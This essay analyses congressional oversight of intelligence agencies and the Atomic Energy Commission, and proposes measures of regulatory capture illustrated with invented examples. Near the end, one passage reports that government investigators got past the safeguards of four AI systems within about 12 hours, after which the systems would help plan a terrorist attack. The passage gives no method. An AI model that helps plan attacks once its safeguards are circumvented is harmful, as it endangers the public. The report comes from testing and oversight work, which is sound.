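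Members may defend a program because they think it works. After the wiretapping program became public, Jane Harman, the House committee's senior Democrat, called it essential. Party loyalty can't easily explain her support, because a Republican president had ordered the program. But within weeks she was also arguing that the administration had broken the law by briefing so few members.

The interrogation briefings produced a sharper dispute. In 2009 Porter Goss wrote that he and other leaders had understood what the CIA was doing, supported it and asked whether the agency needed more help. Nancy Pelosi, who had attended the same first briefing in 2002, said officials had told her that the methods were legal but not that the CIA was already using them. The two accounts differ on whether the leaders had knowingly approved the methods or the CIA had left out the most important fact. At least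 one leader, Harman, had raised concerns, in a secret 2003 letter that questioned the policy and urged the agency not to destroy its interrogation videotapes.

Feinstein's record shows the risk of judging overseers by a single program. In June 2013 she defended the collection of phone records as protecting the country, and that October her committee approved a bill to keep it with new limits. In the same period, she was fighting the CIA over the interrogation report. She may have been closer to one agency than the other, or she may have found one program more convincing. In 2015 she voted for the law that ended bulk collection. An overseer who changes position as the evidence and public debate develop looks less captured than one who keeps defending a program whatever anyone learns about it.

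Knowing about a program and doing nothing is weaker evidence of capture than defending it. In 1973 the CIA's director briefed Representative Lucien Nedzi, who headed the House subcommittee on the agency, about the CIA's own list of its possible abuses. Nedzi kept the information from his colleagues. They found out in 1975, while he was leading the House inquiry into those abuses. Members of his committee rebelled, and the House replaced it with a new one under Otis Pike. Nedzi may have been protecting the CIA, but he may also have believed its assurances that the abuses had stopped, or thought he had to keep the information secret.

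## Turnover, length of service and careers

Outsiders can easily find out how long overseers serve, because Congress publishes the membership of its committees. It is harder to tell whether long service has given an overseer expertise or an attachment to the agency. Of two senators who have each spent twelve years on an intelligence committee, one may have learned which programs run late and which officials give half-answers, while the other may have made friends at the agency and come to take criticism of it personally.

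The founders of the committees limited members to eight years of service because they worried that members would become attached to the agencies. Zegart treats short service as a weakness because members need time to learn. Members who already like an agency may choose to stay longer, so long service could be correlated with sympathy without causing it.

### Ten years on a committee

Zegart calculated the share of members who served at least ten years on each of three committees between 1975 and 2008.

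| | Intelligence | Banking | Armed Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 15% | 31% | 30% |
| House | 5% | 23% | 32% |

The eight-year limit, which the House still has and the Senate abolished in 2005, probably explains much of the gap. A member who left on time could not reach ten years, whether they were attached to the agencies or bored with the work.

The eight-year limit doesn't explain why most members of the House Intelligence Committee stayed four years or less. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics usually "exhausts half" of an eight-year term. If he was right, many House members left at about the time they had learned the basics. That is consistent with neglect, since members who gain little from the work have reason to leave. But some probably lost elections or retired, and those who joined shortly before 2008 had not had time to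 serve longer.

Short service makes it harder for an agency to win over individual committee members, because it has to start again with each replacement. But new members also depend more on the agency for information, which can make the committee easier to mislead.

### New members

In 1993, at the start of the 103rd Congress, 11 of the House committee's 19 members were new. That is 58 percent, though Zegart calls it "nearly two-thirds". Some of the newcomers were probably the younger members House Democrats had decided to add to make the committee more energetic, so high turnover isn't always a sign of neglect.

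The table compares that year with recent Congresses. Members count as new if they were not on the committee in the previous Congress. The 2021 figures come from The Washington Times (2021), and the later ones come from comparing the committees' membership lists.

| Committee | Congress | Members | New | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 103rd, 1993 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| House | 117th, at its start in 2021 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
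| House | 118th, by the end of 2024 | 25 | 13 | 52% |
| House | 119th, by September 2026 | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Senate | 118th, by the end of 2024 | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Senate | 119th, by September 2026 | 17 | 2 | 12% |

Some of the House committee's new members filled new seats, because the committee grew by two members in each of the last two Congresses. Only five of the 25 members at the end of 2024 had left by September 2026.

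Party leaders can also change the membership for their own reasons. In June 2024 the Speaker of the House gave two vacant seats on the intelligence committee to Scott Perry and Ronny Jackson, whom ABC News' *Speaker Johnson appoints two Trump allies to a committee* described as close allies of Donald Trump. According to Axios' *Johnson faces bipartisan uproar over House Intel picks* (2024), the Speaker could do this without his party's steering committee, and he had not consulted Mike Turner, the intelligence committee's Republican chairman. In January 2025 the Speaker declined to reappoint Turner as chairman. The Washington Times (2025) reported speculation that Turner had fallen out of favor with Trump, who was about to return to the presidency.

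A Speaker could use this power to remove members whom an agency had won over or independent members who annoyed the president. The turnover rate would be the same in both cases.

### Long service in the Senate

Eight of the Senate committee's 17 members in 2026, or 47 percent, had served in at least five Congresses in a row. Comparing this with Zegart's 15 percent would be misleading, because a membership list for a single year overrepresents people who stay a long time. A senator who serves for twenty years appears on the lists for ten Congresses, while one who serves for two years appears on only one.

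A fairer comparison includes everyone who served over a longer period. Of the 25 senators who served on the committee between 2017 and 2026, eight (32 percent) served in all five Congresses. The share with ten years' service is higher, because some of the others, including Dianne Feinstein, had joined long before 2017. The share of long-serving members on the Senate committee has therefore at least doubled since the period Zegart studied.

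The House kept its limit, so comparing the two committees provides a rough test. If long service makes members attached to the agencies, the Senate committee should have softened relative to the House committee after 2005. Two coders could check this by using the same rule to identify hard questions in both committees' hearings before and after the change.

The evidence so far is mixed. After 2005 the Senate committee accused the CIA of deceiving its overseers, but it also backed the bulk collection of phone records. Ron Wyden, who opposed that program, was on the committee by 2004 and still there in 2026. His record shows that long service doesn't always make an overseer less critical, though he may be unusual.

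### Members with power elsewhere

Zegart also counted members she calls "movers and shakers", who held powerful positions elsewhere in Congress. In the Senate, these are the party leaders and their deputies, the president pro tempore, the chair and senior minority member of each standing committee, and everyone on the Appropriations Committee.

| Year | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
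| 1977 (House: 1978) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| 1987 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| 1997 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| 2007 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Zegart takes the decline in powerful members' share of seats since 1987 as a sign that they increasingly avoid the intelligence committees. The Senate trend depends heavily on the starting year, because the share in 2007 was almost the same as in 1977. The House share fell by 19 percentage points between 1997 and 2007, but the committee had only two fewer powerful members and four more seats.

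The definition of "powerful" also affects the result. The Senate reserves two of the committee's seats for members of the Appropriations Committee, who all count as powerful, so at least two of the five in 2007 were there because of that rule. The House definition also includes everyone on the Rules Committee and the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee.

Even a real decline would be weak evidence about capture, because powerful members can more easily win support for a budget cut but have less time for oversight, and an agency has more to gain from winning them over.

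### Staff who used to work for the agencies

Many committee staff have worked for the agencies they now help oversee. In 2003 Loch Johnson wrote that most staff on both intelligence committees had done so. Johnson and Wieder (2017), in *Spooks on the Hill*, tried to count them for the newspaper company McClatchy. A congressional tracking service gave them the names of 132 Senate and 135 House staff who had worked on the committees, excluding clerks, administrative staff and spokespeople. They searched LinkedIn profiles, congressional records, executive profiles and, in a few cases, press reports, obituaries and interviews.

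For the years 2001 to 2017, the reporters found more than 50 Senate staff members and nearly 50 House staff members with an intelligence background, more than a third of each group. These figures are minimums, because the reporters could not establish the background of dozens of people. If there were 40 such people and all had worked in intelligence, the share for the two committees together would rise from about 37 percent to 52 percent.

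Former staff members estimated that half to three quarters of their colleagues had come from the agencies, and one former staff director said that "all but a couple" of his professional staff had. They were recalling their colleagues at a particular time, while the reporters counted everyone who had worked there over many years. If former intelligence officers stayed longer than other staff, they would make up a larger share of the office in any one year than of the full list.

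Johnson and Wieder point out that agriculture committees hire people from agribusiness and armed services committees hire veterans, but they give no figures for those committees to compare with the count. It is therefore unclear whether the intelligence committees rely more heavily on insiders than other committees do.

Former agency employees can make oversight more rigorous. Mieke Eoyang, a lawyer who worked for the House committee from 2007 to 2010 and had no intelligence background, recalled officials who would answer only a precisely worded question and might say, "We don't do that under that authority." Someone who has worked at the agency is more likely to ask which authority it does use. Loch Johnson found that some staff could not bring themselves to criticize their former agencies, but just as often the committees benefited from people who could tell when old colleagues were spinning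 the facts. He still thought the committees should hire more outsiders.

Eoyang worried about staff who left the committee and went back to an agency. "They have particular programs they like," she said. "They have contractors they like." Another former staff member said the agencies treated committee staff "as royalty" when they traveled. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst, was working for the House committee in 2009, years after leaving the agency. He said a CIA official pressed him that year to accept the agency's analysis of Iran's nuclear program. The CIA evidently tried to use its connection to him, but he said he was appalled, so it does not seem to have won him over.

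The CIA told the reporters that it does not let current employees serve on the committees' staff. This keeps staff members from answering to two employers, but former employees on the staff may still hope to return to the agency.

More than 40 of the former insiders came from the CIA and only one from the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds spy satellites. The Senate committee repeatedly tried to cancel satellite programs, which fits the idea that staff protect their former agencies. But the same committee wrote the highly critical study of CIA interrogations, so its staff's ties to the CIA did not always make it lenient.

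### Comparing people with themselves

Scholars of regulation have found better ways to study the "revolving door", the movement of people between government and the organizations it oversees. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether to grant patents. Some later go to work for firms that file applications with the office.

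Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They accounted for how readily each examiner granted patents in general, so the result doesn't simply reflect lenient examiners being more likely to leave. But an examiner who admires a firm's work might both grant it more patents and later join it for that reason. They used several further tests to separate capture from innocent explanations like this one.

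- They looked at other firms near the future employer, on the theory that people who want to live in a particular city will want to please several employers there. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, they report that examiners extended much of the same leniency to those firms. Admiration for one firm's work would not explain this.
- They checked examiners who stayed in their jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) notes that these examiners showed no similar bias, which makes loyalty to a home city an unlikely explanation.
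- They compared good and bad years for hiring. The leniency was strongest when firms were actively hiring examiners and weaker during recessions.
- They measured the quality of the patents by how often later patents cited them. The patents that examiners granted to future employers received fewer citations, so the examiners were probably not just better at recognizing good inventions.

A similar study of intelligence overseers could compare the same person's work before and after a job prospect appears. Suppose Maria, a committee staff member, reviews programs at several agencies and either recommends cutting each program's budget request or lets it through. Then the CIA starts hiring people with her background.

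| Share of reviews in which Maria recommends a cut | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA programs | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Other agencies' programs | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

The difference between the two changes is −20 − (−5) = −15 points. Maria became more lenient toward everyone, perhaps because the committee had a new chair, but much more so toward her possible employer. Expertise alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern, because anything she had learned about spotting waste should also help her with CIA programs.

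The CIA's programs may also have improved in the meantime. Researchers could test this by checking how colleagues who didn't want a CIA job judged the same programs. They could also see whether the programs Maria approved later ran over budget more often than those her colleagues approved. Like patent citations, overruns would show whether leniency led to worse decisions.

### When a job prospect appears

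Outsiders rarely know when someone receives a job offer or starts hoping for one. In *The Lure of the Private Sector*, Egerod instead estimates the job prospects of members of Congress from the success of former members who had similar jobs before Congress and became lobbyists afterward. The same method could work for the staff of the intelligence committees. If the CIA hired one of the last ten people to leave the committees but five of the next ten, the remaining staff would have good reason to think it might hire them too.

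The prospect of another job doesn't always make people lenient. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, describe a rival view in which the hope of a private-sector job encourages regulators to do good work. Shepherd and You (2019), in *Exit Strategy*, argue that congressional staff who may become lobbyists have reason to show their legislative skills while still in Congress.

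An intelligence agency might likewise want to hire the staff member who asked it the hardest questions. Researchers should therefore look separately at how much work people do and whom it helps. A staff member who hopes for a CIA job might write more memos, all arguing for the CIA's budget.

### What the study would need

To apply this design to the intelligence committees, researchers would need five kinds of data:

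- each staff member's dates of service, previous employers and next employer
- the programs each person reviewed, and when
- the cuts, conditions and questions each person recommended
- the later cost and performance of those programs
- the number of committee staff each agency hired every year

Only the first is partly public, and even that is unreliable. Loch Johnson wrote in 2003 that a "remarkable number" of staff took or resumed jobs with the agencies after leaving the committees. The best-known was George Tenet, who ran the Senate committee's staff before becoming CIA director. Johnson and Wieder found only a few people who had moved from the committees to the agencies. Such moves may have become less common, but a LinkedIn search would also miss people who returned to secret work.

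The committees are also small. Suppose four staff members a year went to work for agencies they had reviewed, or 64 people over 16 years. If each had completed ten reviews for each of the four percentages in Maria's table, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 7 points, or somewhat more because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other. A real 15-point effect would be clear, but a 5-point effect could easily be chance. For Maria alone, the margin would be nearly 60 points, so the study could show that job prospects influenced the staff as a group, but not whether they had influenced her.

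Most of these records are secret, so someone with a clearance, such as an auditor working for Congress, would have to do the research. The auditor could publish the overall result without identifying any person or program.

Members' careers are easier to follow, but the cases are fewer and harder to interpret. In 2004 Porter Goss left the House committee to become director of the CIA. He had warmed to the agencies before then, perhaps because he wanted the job, but the change came when his own party took the White House, which alone could explain it. The president also chooses the CIA's director, so a member who wanted the post would have reason to please the White House even when it disagreed with the agency.

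## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a test of the measures

Researchers can rarely check whether an indicator of capture is accurate, because nobody has a list of committees known to be captured. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a useful test case because many observers regarded it as a partner of the nuclear program it oversaw. If the usual measures work, applying them to this committee should reveal the partnership.

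The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created both the committee and the agency it oversaw, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee, and the AEC had to keep them "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, no other permanent joint committee of modern times had the power to write legislation. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

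Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal wrote a study of the committee in 1961 and a book, *Government of the Atom*, in 1963. In the study, which the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, they called the committee probably the most powerful congressional committee in the nation's history. They thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission", meaning that its members wanted to develop atomic energy and worked together to do it.

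### The committee's scores

The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a White House file, reproduces the committee's own lists of its laws and hearings. The table's figures for laws and hearing days are counts of the entries in those lists. Its figures for members come from membership lists that the Congressional Research Service reprinted.

| Measure | The committee's record | First impression |
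|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Published hearings on 42 days in 1957 | Very active |
| Legislation | 75 atomic energy laws from 1946 to 1973, including 14 in 1957 and 1958 | Productive |
| Length of service | 21 to 23 of 65 members (about a third) served ten years or more | Experienced |
| New members | None of the 18 at the start of 1967 | Very stable |
| Staff | About 20, when a 1946 law allowed most committees 10 | Well equipped |
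| Budget | Defended the AEC's money and authorized projects the executive opposed | Powerful and supportive |
| Reports | Many, usually written so that all members could agree | Hard to interpret |

The committee looks far more active than the intelligence committees, so a researcher who equated activity with independence would have rated it highly independent. Its members' length of service would not have raised much suspicion either, since the share who stayed ten years was close to what Zegart found for the Armed Services Committees.

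The number of days of published hearings does not even track changes in the committee's own behavior. Green and Rosenthal described the committee as relatively passive from 1947 until late 1949, and as a force in making policy from 1955 to 1958. Yet it published hearings for 40 days in 1949, all before September, and for 42 days in 1957. A single investigation of the atomic project took up 22 of the days in 1949. These counts leave out closed hearings that the committee never published, so the true totals may differ by more.

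The staff figure of about 20 does not include people on loan from the executive branch, and the 1946 act let the committee use the AEC's own personnel and facilities. Borrowed experts could help members understand a reactor design, but they would also be helping to inspect their own employer. Senator Stuart Symington, who joined the committee in 1971, was shocked by how close it was to the AEC and the Pentagon. He was particularly disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's program for nuclear ships and submarines.

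Among the standard measures, the committee's record on the budget is the clearest warning sign of capture. By Green and Rosenthal's account, the committee rejected budget ceilings that ruled out programs it wanted. In its early years it generally defended the AEC against the House Appropriations Committee, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to win a compromise the AEC could accept. In 1951 the Senate let three of the committee's members sit with its appropriators on atomic spending, which Power Magazine describes as essentially handing over the power of the purse. The House appropriators gave the committee no such role, and their relations with it were stormy.

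A researcher who measured only what share of the committee's budget cuts survived would have missed this, because the committee fought mainly for more spending.

### Which way the committee pushed

The direction of pressure is whether overseers push a program to grow and move faster, or to be safer, lawful and better tested. A strong independent committee could match the Joint Committee in hearings, laws, staff and experience, but we would expect it to push for testing and restraint much more often.

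Green and Rosenthal wrote that from late 1949 the committee urged a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand its programs. The political scientist H. L. Nieburg noted in 1962 that the committee had received credit for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and for saving the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, from hostile Navy leaders. In 1956 it held six days of hearings whose titles referred to accelerating civilian nuclear power.

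*Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, reports that two of them traced attention to civilian nuclear power through congressional hearings and an index of magazine articles. Measuring attention doesn't show whether it was favorable or critical, so a study of capture must also code for that.

A researcher could code direction in four steps.

1. Collect the committee's reports, its letters to the agency and its changes to the budget for each year.
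2. Split them into separate demands, since one report may ask for a new reactor and a better radiation monitor.
3. Mark each demand "expand" if it asks for more, bigger or sooner, "check" if it asks for safety, legality, testing or delay until better evidence arrives, and "neither" if it does not fit.
4. Note whether the agency already wanted what the committee demanded.

If E is the number of "expand" demands and C the number of "check" demands, a simple score is

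D = (E − C) / (E + C)

D runs from +1, when every coded demand is for expansion, to −1, when every one is for a check. Suppose two committees each make 40 demands in a year. The first makes 24 to expand, 6 to check and 10 that are neither, so D = (24 − 6)/(24 + 6) = 0.6. The second makes 12 to expand, 18 to check and 10 that are neither, so D = (12 − 18)/(12 + 18) = −0.2. The two committees would appear equally active if we only counted their demands.

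The same formula works with dollars. If a committee adds $50 million for a reactor and $5 million for research on radiation injuries, D = 45/55, or about 0.8. Both are increases, but the research money counts as a check. Treating all added money as promotion would penalize a committee for funding safety.

Some of the Joint Committee's actions show where coders would need firm rules.

| Action | Code | Reason |
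|---|---|---|
| Helping to save the Nautilus | Expand | The program would otherwise have been smaller or later |
| Demanding information the AEC had withheld | Neither, at first | Members can use information to promote a program or to test it |
| Creating an advisory committee on reactor safety by law in 1957 | Check | It added expert review |
| Limiting the nuclear industry's liability in the same law | Expand | It made reactors less risky for investors |

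The last two actions belong to one law, so giving each law a single code would record only one of them. Two people should code the same sample separately, as with hard and soft questions, because they may disagree about whether a demand for "efficiency" is a check.

Most of the material for such a study exists. Stanford Libraries' *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* describes a collection of the published hearings and reports. The committee's letters are harder to access, but archivists have opened some of its files to the public.

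Step 4 is needed because an agency may resist growth. If a committee keeps asking for reactors that the agency thinks are premature, D will be high even though the committee is not doing what the agency wants.

### Fallout and reactor safety

Others warned the public about radiation before the committee did. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the diary of David Bradley, an Army doctor who monitored radioactivity during the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Bradley concluded that radioactivity could affect land and people for centuries. His book *No Place to Hide* became a best-seller after a magazine printed excerpts in 1948.

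In April 1955, the committee published its first hearing with "health and safety" in the title. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat the year before, which made the danger hard to ignore. The timing fits Johnson's shock theory.

But the committee continued to examine fallout, holding eight days of hearings in 1957, four in 1959, four on radiation standards and fallout in 1962, and seven more in 1963. It published the testimony, along with summaries of several hearings. Even if some members hoped to reassure the public, the committee gave critics a great deal of evidence they could use. A coder would have to read the transcripts to find out whether members challenged the AEC's estimates or helped defend them.

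Some members look better on reactor safety. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers doubted that enough was known to show that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction to begin anyway. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, took up the advisers' concern and attacked the agency for acting in secret. Mazuzan and Walker devote two chapters to the dispute and the court case that followed.

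The committee then held three days of hearings in March 1957 on both reactor safety and the industry's insurance. The law creating the safety advisory committee and limiting liability took effect that September. Members may have wanted better safety for its own sake, or because an accident could have ended public support for nuclear power. The added review was useful to people living near a reactor either way, but members with the second motive might not ask whether the reactor should be built at all.

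In the early 1970s the committee came under more pressure over safety. Outside groups argued that the AEC could not properly promote and regulate the same industry. Some committee members began to share the public's concerns, while others resisted broadening the committee's scope to energy in general. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

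### The case for the committee

The committee's defenders can point to its success in getting information. In the mid-1950s Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, withheld some information from the committee because he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. Anderson fought him bitterly. Strauss turned down another term in 1958, and the committee's senators approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he accepted their view of how to run the agency.

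In 1954 the committee also gained the right to information on atomic matters from every government agency, including the Defense Department. It usually insisted on hearing about decisions before the executive made them. The intelligence committees have often learned about programs too late to influence them, so it makes sense that the 9/11 Commission thought Congress might copy the Joint Committee. "It had a lot of prestige. It had a lot of power," a commission spokesman said, according to Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004).

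The fight with Strauss shows why a hostile tone can mislead. A coder would probably have rated Anderson's questions as hard, and the conflict was evidently real. But members could be tough on Strauss, the AEC's chairman, and still support the program he ran. During the same years, the committee was pressing the executive to build civilian reactors faster.

The committee's power also did not always give Congress as a whole more power. Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them, and he sought a seat on the Joint Committee partly to find out. In 1974 he sponsored a bill that required the committee to report to both chambers every year. The Office of Management and Budget's memo on the bill told the president that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed, although the committee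 already published numerous reports.

The committee backed Symington's bill unanimously, which counts in its favor. But by then Congress had been relying on the committee for 28 years. Green and Rosenthal found that few legislators knew much about atomic energy, and that they trusted the committee's judgment somewhat more than other committees'. Both chambers also had fewer alternatives because they received the same bill from the same committee.

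### Captured, or committed from the start?

The committee defended the program even against the president's budget. A neglectful or deferential committee would not have done so, but a captured one might have, and so might one whose members shared the program's aims before anyone at the agency tried to win them over.

Shared aims explain most of this committee's record better than capture does. In 1946 Senator Brien McMahon, the act's main sponsor and the committee's first chairman, told the Senate that Congress needed a way to watch over the AEC, assist it with new laws and change its powers when necessary. He therefore expected the committee to support the agency as well as inspect it, even before the agency had started work. The committee later pushed the AEC to do more than the agency thought prudent, and McCone sided with the committee against the president's budget policy. If either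 body captured the other, the committee may have captured the AEC.

The naval program comes closer to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because Rickover was an official whose program benefited from his influence over the committee. Symington's complaint doesn't prove that Rickover changed anyone's mind, since the members he allied with may have already wanted nuclear submarines. The industry, rather than the agency, may have won members over. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", but that was a critic's charge, and members could have promoted reactors without companies persuading them to.

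A researcher could test these explanations by calculating D for each member in each year of service. If members shared the program's aims from the start, their scores should be high from the first year onward. If officials won them over, the scores should rise with briefings, visits and years on the committee. High first-year scores could also result from party leaders choosing enthusiasts, so the study would need members' earlier speeches and votes on nuclear matters as well.

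The distinction between capture and sincere enthusiasm matters more for assigning blame than for protecting the public. A family living near a reactor needs someone to test the AEC's safety claims, and is no better protected if the overseers fail to do so out of enthusiasm. But enthusiasm can be legitimate in an elected legislator. Many Americans had high hopes for atomic energy in 1946, and a committee that promoted it could reasonably claim to be acting for them. That claim weakened as voters grew more worried about accidents, waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly because secrecy made it hard for them to judge the committee's work.

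The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. Limits on gifts, visits and jobs might help if officials are winning over their overseers, but they would have done little about members who already believed in the program when they joined the committee. Congress would instead have needed to appoint some skeptics or give oversight of safety to a separate committee with its own access to the secrets.

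## Party conflict, quiet compliance and other explanations for the same numbers

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that shared enthusiasm for a program can look like capture. Party loyalty can too, and it can make a committee look independent when the president belongs to the other party.

### Investigating the other party's president

Under divided government, one party holds the White House and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in 1991 that divided government did not lead to more high-profile investigations of the executive. He counted only investigations that drew at least 20 days of front-page coverage in the *New York Times*. Researchers who also counted smaller ones have mostly found that party matters.

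David Parker and Matthew Dull studied 1,015 investigative hearings from 1947 to 2004, measuring how often Congress investigated, for how many days, and how many pages it published. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), they found that the House investigated more often and for longer under divided government, but the Senate did not. Congress also investigated less when the president was popular.

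In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) used a broader definition. They searched summaries of hearings from 1953 to 2006 for words that suggested misconduct, and a team of coders kept the hearings that included a specific allegation against someone in the executive branch. That left 3,507 hearings. In another 9,761, committees oversaw the executive, sometimes critically, without alleging misconduct, so hearings with allegations made up about a quarter of the total.

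The president's approval rating fell when Congress held more days of accusatory hearings, but routine oversight had no such effect. Unpopular presidents may also attract more investigations, so Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session to separate cause from effect. A busier calendar leads to more hearings but has no obvious direct effect on the president's popularity. The drop in approval gives a majority party a motive to accuse the other party's president and spare its own.

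In Good Authority, the same two scholars describe a longer record of every congressional investigation of the executive from 1898 to 2014, with nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Congress investigated more under divided government throughout, but the difference was greatest when the parties were far apart. From the late 1930s through the 1970s, when they were closer, committees routinely investigated presidents of their own party. For example, J. William Fulbright, a Democrat, harshly examined President Lyndon Johnson's interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. Loch Johnson's study of how members questioned CIA witnesses ends in 1990, early in the present period of growing polarization, so it may understate how much party matters now.

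Voters seem to be part of the reason. Until the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913, state legislatures chose most senators, while voters already elected the House. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* compares the Senate with the House and finds that the amendment made the Senate much more likely to investigate under divided government.

Party conflict does not explain all oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that committees also direct oversight at their ideological allies in the agencies, apparently to support and improve policy. A Brookings (2016) paper on the 100 most significant investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012 concluded that divided government neither prevents a good investigation nor guarantees one. Party conflict therefore seems to predict how often Congress makes accusations better than how well it investigates them.

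More hearings may not leave Congress better informed. Ban, Park and You (2022) measured how much analytical information witnesses gave Congress and found that officials gave significantly less under divided government. If the number of hearings rises by half and each one yields a third less information, Congress learns no more than before.

Some programs may also avoid investigation by a hostile majority. Parker wrote in Big Sky Politics' *divided government matters* (2010) that partisan investigations do not target the deals in which members support spending in one another's districts. He thought this was why Congress had been so lax about the agency that regulated offshore drilling. Parker and Dull (2013), in *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, found that House committees that distribute benefits to districts conducted fewer investigations. Both parties could therefore be lenient toward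 a program with contractors in many states, even if its officials had not won over any of its overseers.

### How the intelligence committees divided

Marvin Ott, a former deputy staff director of the Senate committee, thinks it worked best under David Boren, a Democrat, and William Cohen, a Republican. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, he writes that they kept party out of the committee's business and hired staff for their expertise. He says that later chairmen in the 1990s hired staff for political loyalty, the staff split by party, and chairmen increasingly used intelligence as a political weapon.

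Ott was judging a committee he had helped to run, and some of what he praises would worry a researcher looking for capture. Most of the staff had worked for the agencies, and the committees could defend the agencies against attacks in the press. He also thinks that Dianne Feinstein's fight with the CIA over interrogation badly damaged relations between them, but that fight is some of the best evidence that the committee was independent. Cooperation between the parties can help a committee check an agency's claims or help it protect the agency.

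The House and Senate intelligence committees both investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. In the House, Republicans and Democrats wrote rival memos about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and in 2018 they published conflicting accounts of the affair. According to Good Authority, Devin Nunes, the House committee's Republican chairman, had secretly met with the White House to share intelligence while his committee was supposed to be investigating the White House. After Democrats won the House in 2018, Nunes swapped roles with Adam Schiff, the committee's senior Democrat, and the committee turned its attention to the White House and Russia.

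The Senate committee investigated the same subject under the same president, but its Republican chairman, Richard Burr, and senior Democrat, Mark Warner, worked together. Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell in 2020 that people widely regarded the Senate inquiry, which had produced five reports, as a success. Party pressure evidently did not force the House committee to split. The chairs may have made the difference, although senators also face voters less often and represent whole states.

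Nunes was tough on the FBI, so coders who scored only his treatment of the bureau might have called him independent. But the FBI was investigating people close to his own party's president, and Ott thought Nunes saw his job as defending Trump. An overseer can serve the White House by attacking an agency. Porter Goss's attacks on the White House had likewise served the agencies.

### The same member under two presidents

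An independent overseer holds an agency to the same standard whichever party runs it. A researcher can test for this by comparing the questions a member asks under presidents of each party. The table shows the share of questions from three invented members that count as hard under Ann and Ben's rule.

| Member | Own party's president | Other party's president | Gap | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
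| Alice | 10% | 60% | 50 points | Party loyalty |
| Bruno | 10% | 12% | 2 points | Capture, neglect or deference |
| Carla | 45% | 50% | 5 points | Independence |

Alice is a demanding overseer half the time, but that gives the public little protection. If her own party starts an unlawful program, it could run for four years before she asks much about it. Bruno passes a test based only on the gap, because he is equally gentle with everyone. The test should therefore require both a small gap and a high share of hard questions under the member's own party.

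An agency may also behave worse under one president than another. Researchers can check this by comparing how members of each party question the agency before and after the White House changes parties. If the agency has become worse, members of both parties should ask more hard questions. If party loyalty is the cause, one party should ask more and the other fewer.

The eight senators who have served on the intelligence committee in every Congress since 2017 are good subjects because they have overseen the agencies through two changes of party in the White House, from Trump to Joe Biden and back to Trump. If a senator became gentler with the agencies after the first change and tougher again after the second, a gradual attachment to them would be an unlikely explanation. However, eight people are too few to support broad conclusions.

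### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026). Democrats will take over the committees when the new Congress meets in January 2027, while Trump remains president. Republicans hold the outgoing Senate 53 to 47, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026).

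Robert Garcia, who expects to lead the House Oversight Committee, told the administration to "LAWYER UP." Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, is preparing hearings on AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Government Accountability Office investigators had shown that four popular AI systems would help a user plan a terrorist attack. The investigators got past each system's safeguards within about 12 hours, Hassan said in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). She wants companies to have to prove that their safeguards work before they release models.

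The change in party control is a useful natural test because the committees will have new leaders while the president stays the same. The number of hearings will probably rise under almost any explanation, since the president's opponents will be able to call them. The share of hard questions is a better measure because members in the minority can ask those too.

| Explanation | Expected result in 2027 and 2028 | Expected result if a Democrat becomes president in 2029 |
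|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats press the agencies and Republicans defend them | The parties switch roles |
| Capture by one agency | The new majority attacks the White House but spares that agency | Both parties still spare it |
| Neglect | More work on subjects voters care about, little on secret programs | Effort still follows voters' interest |
| Deference | Members hold back on national security whatever else they investigate | They still hold back |
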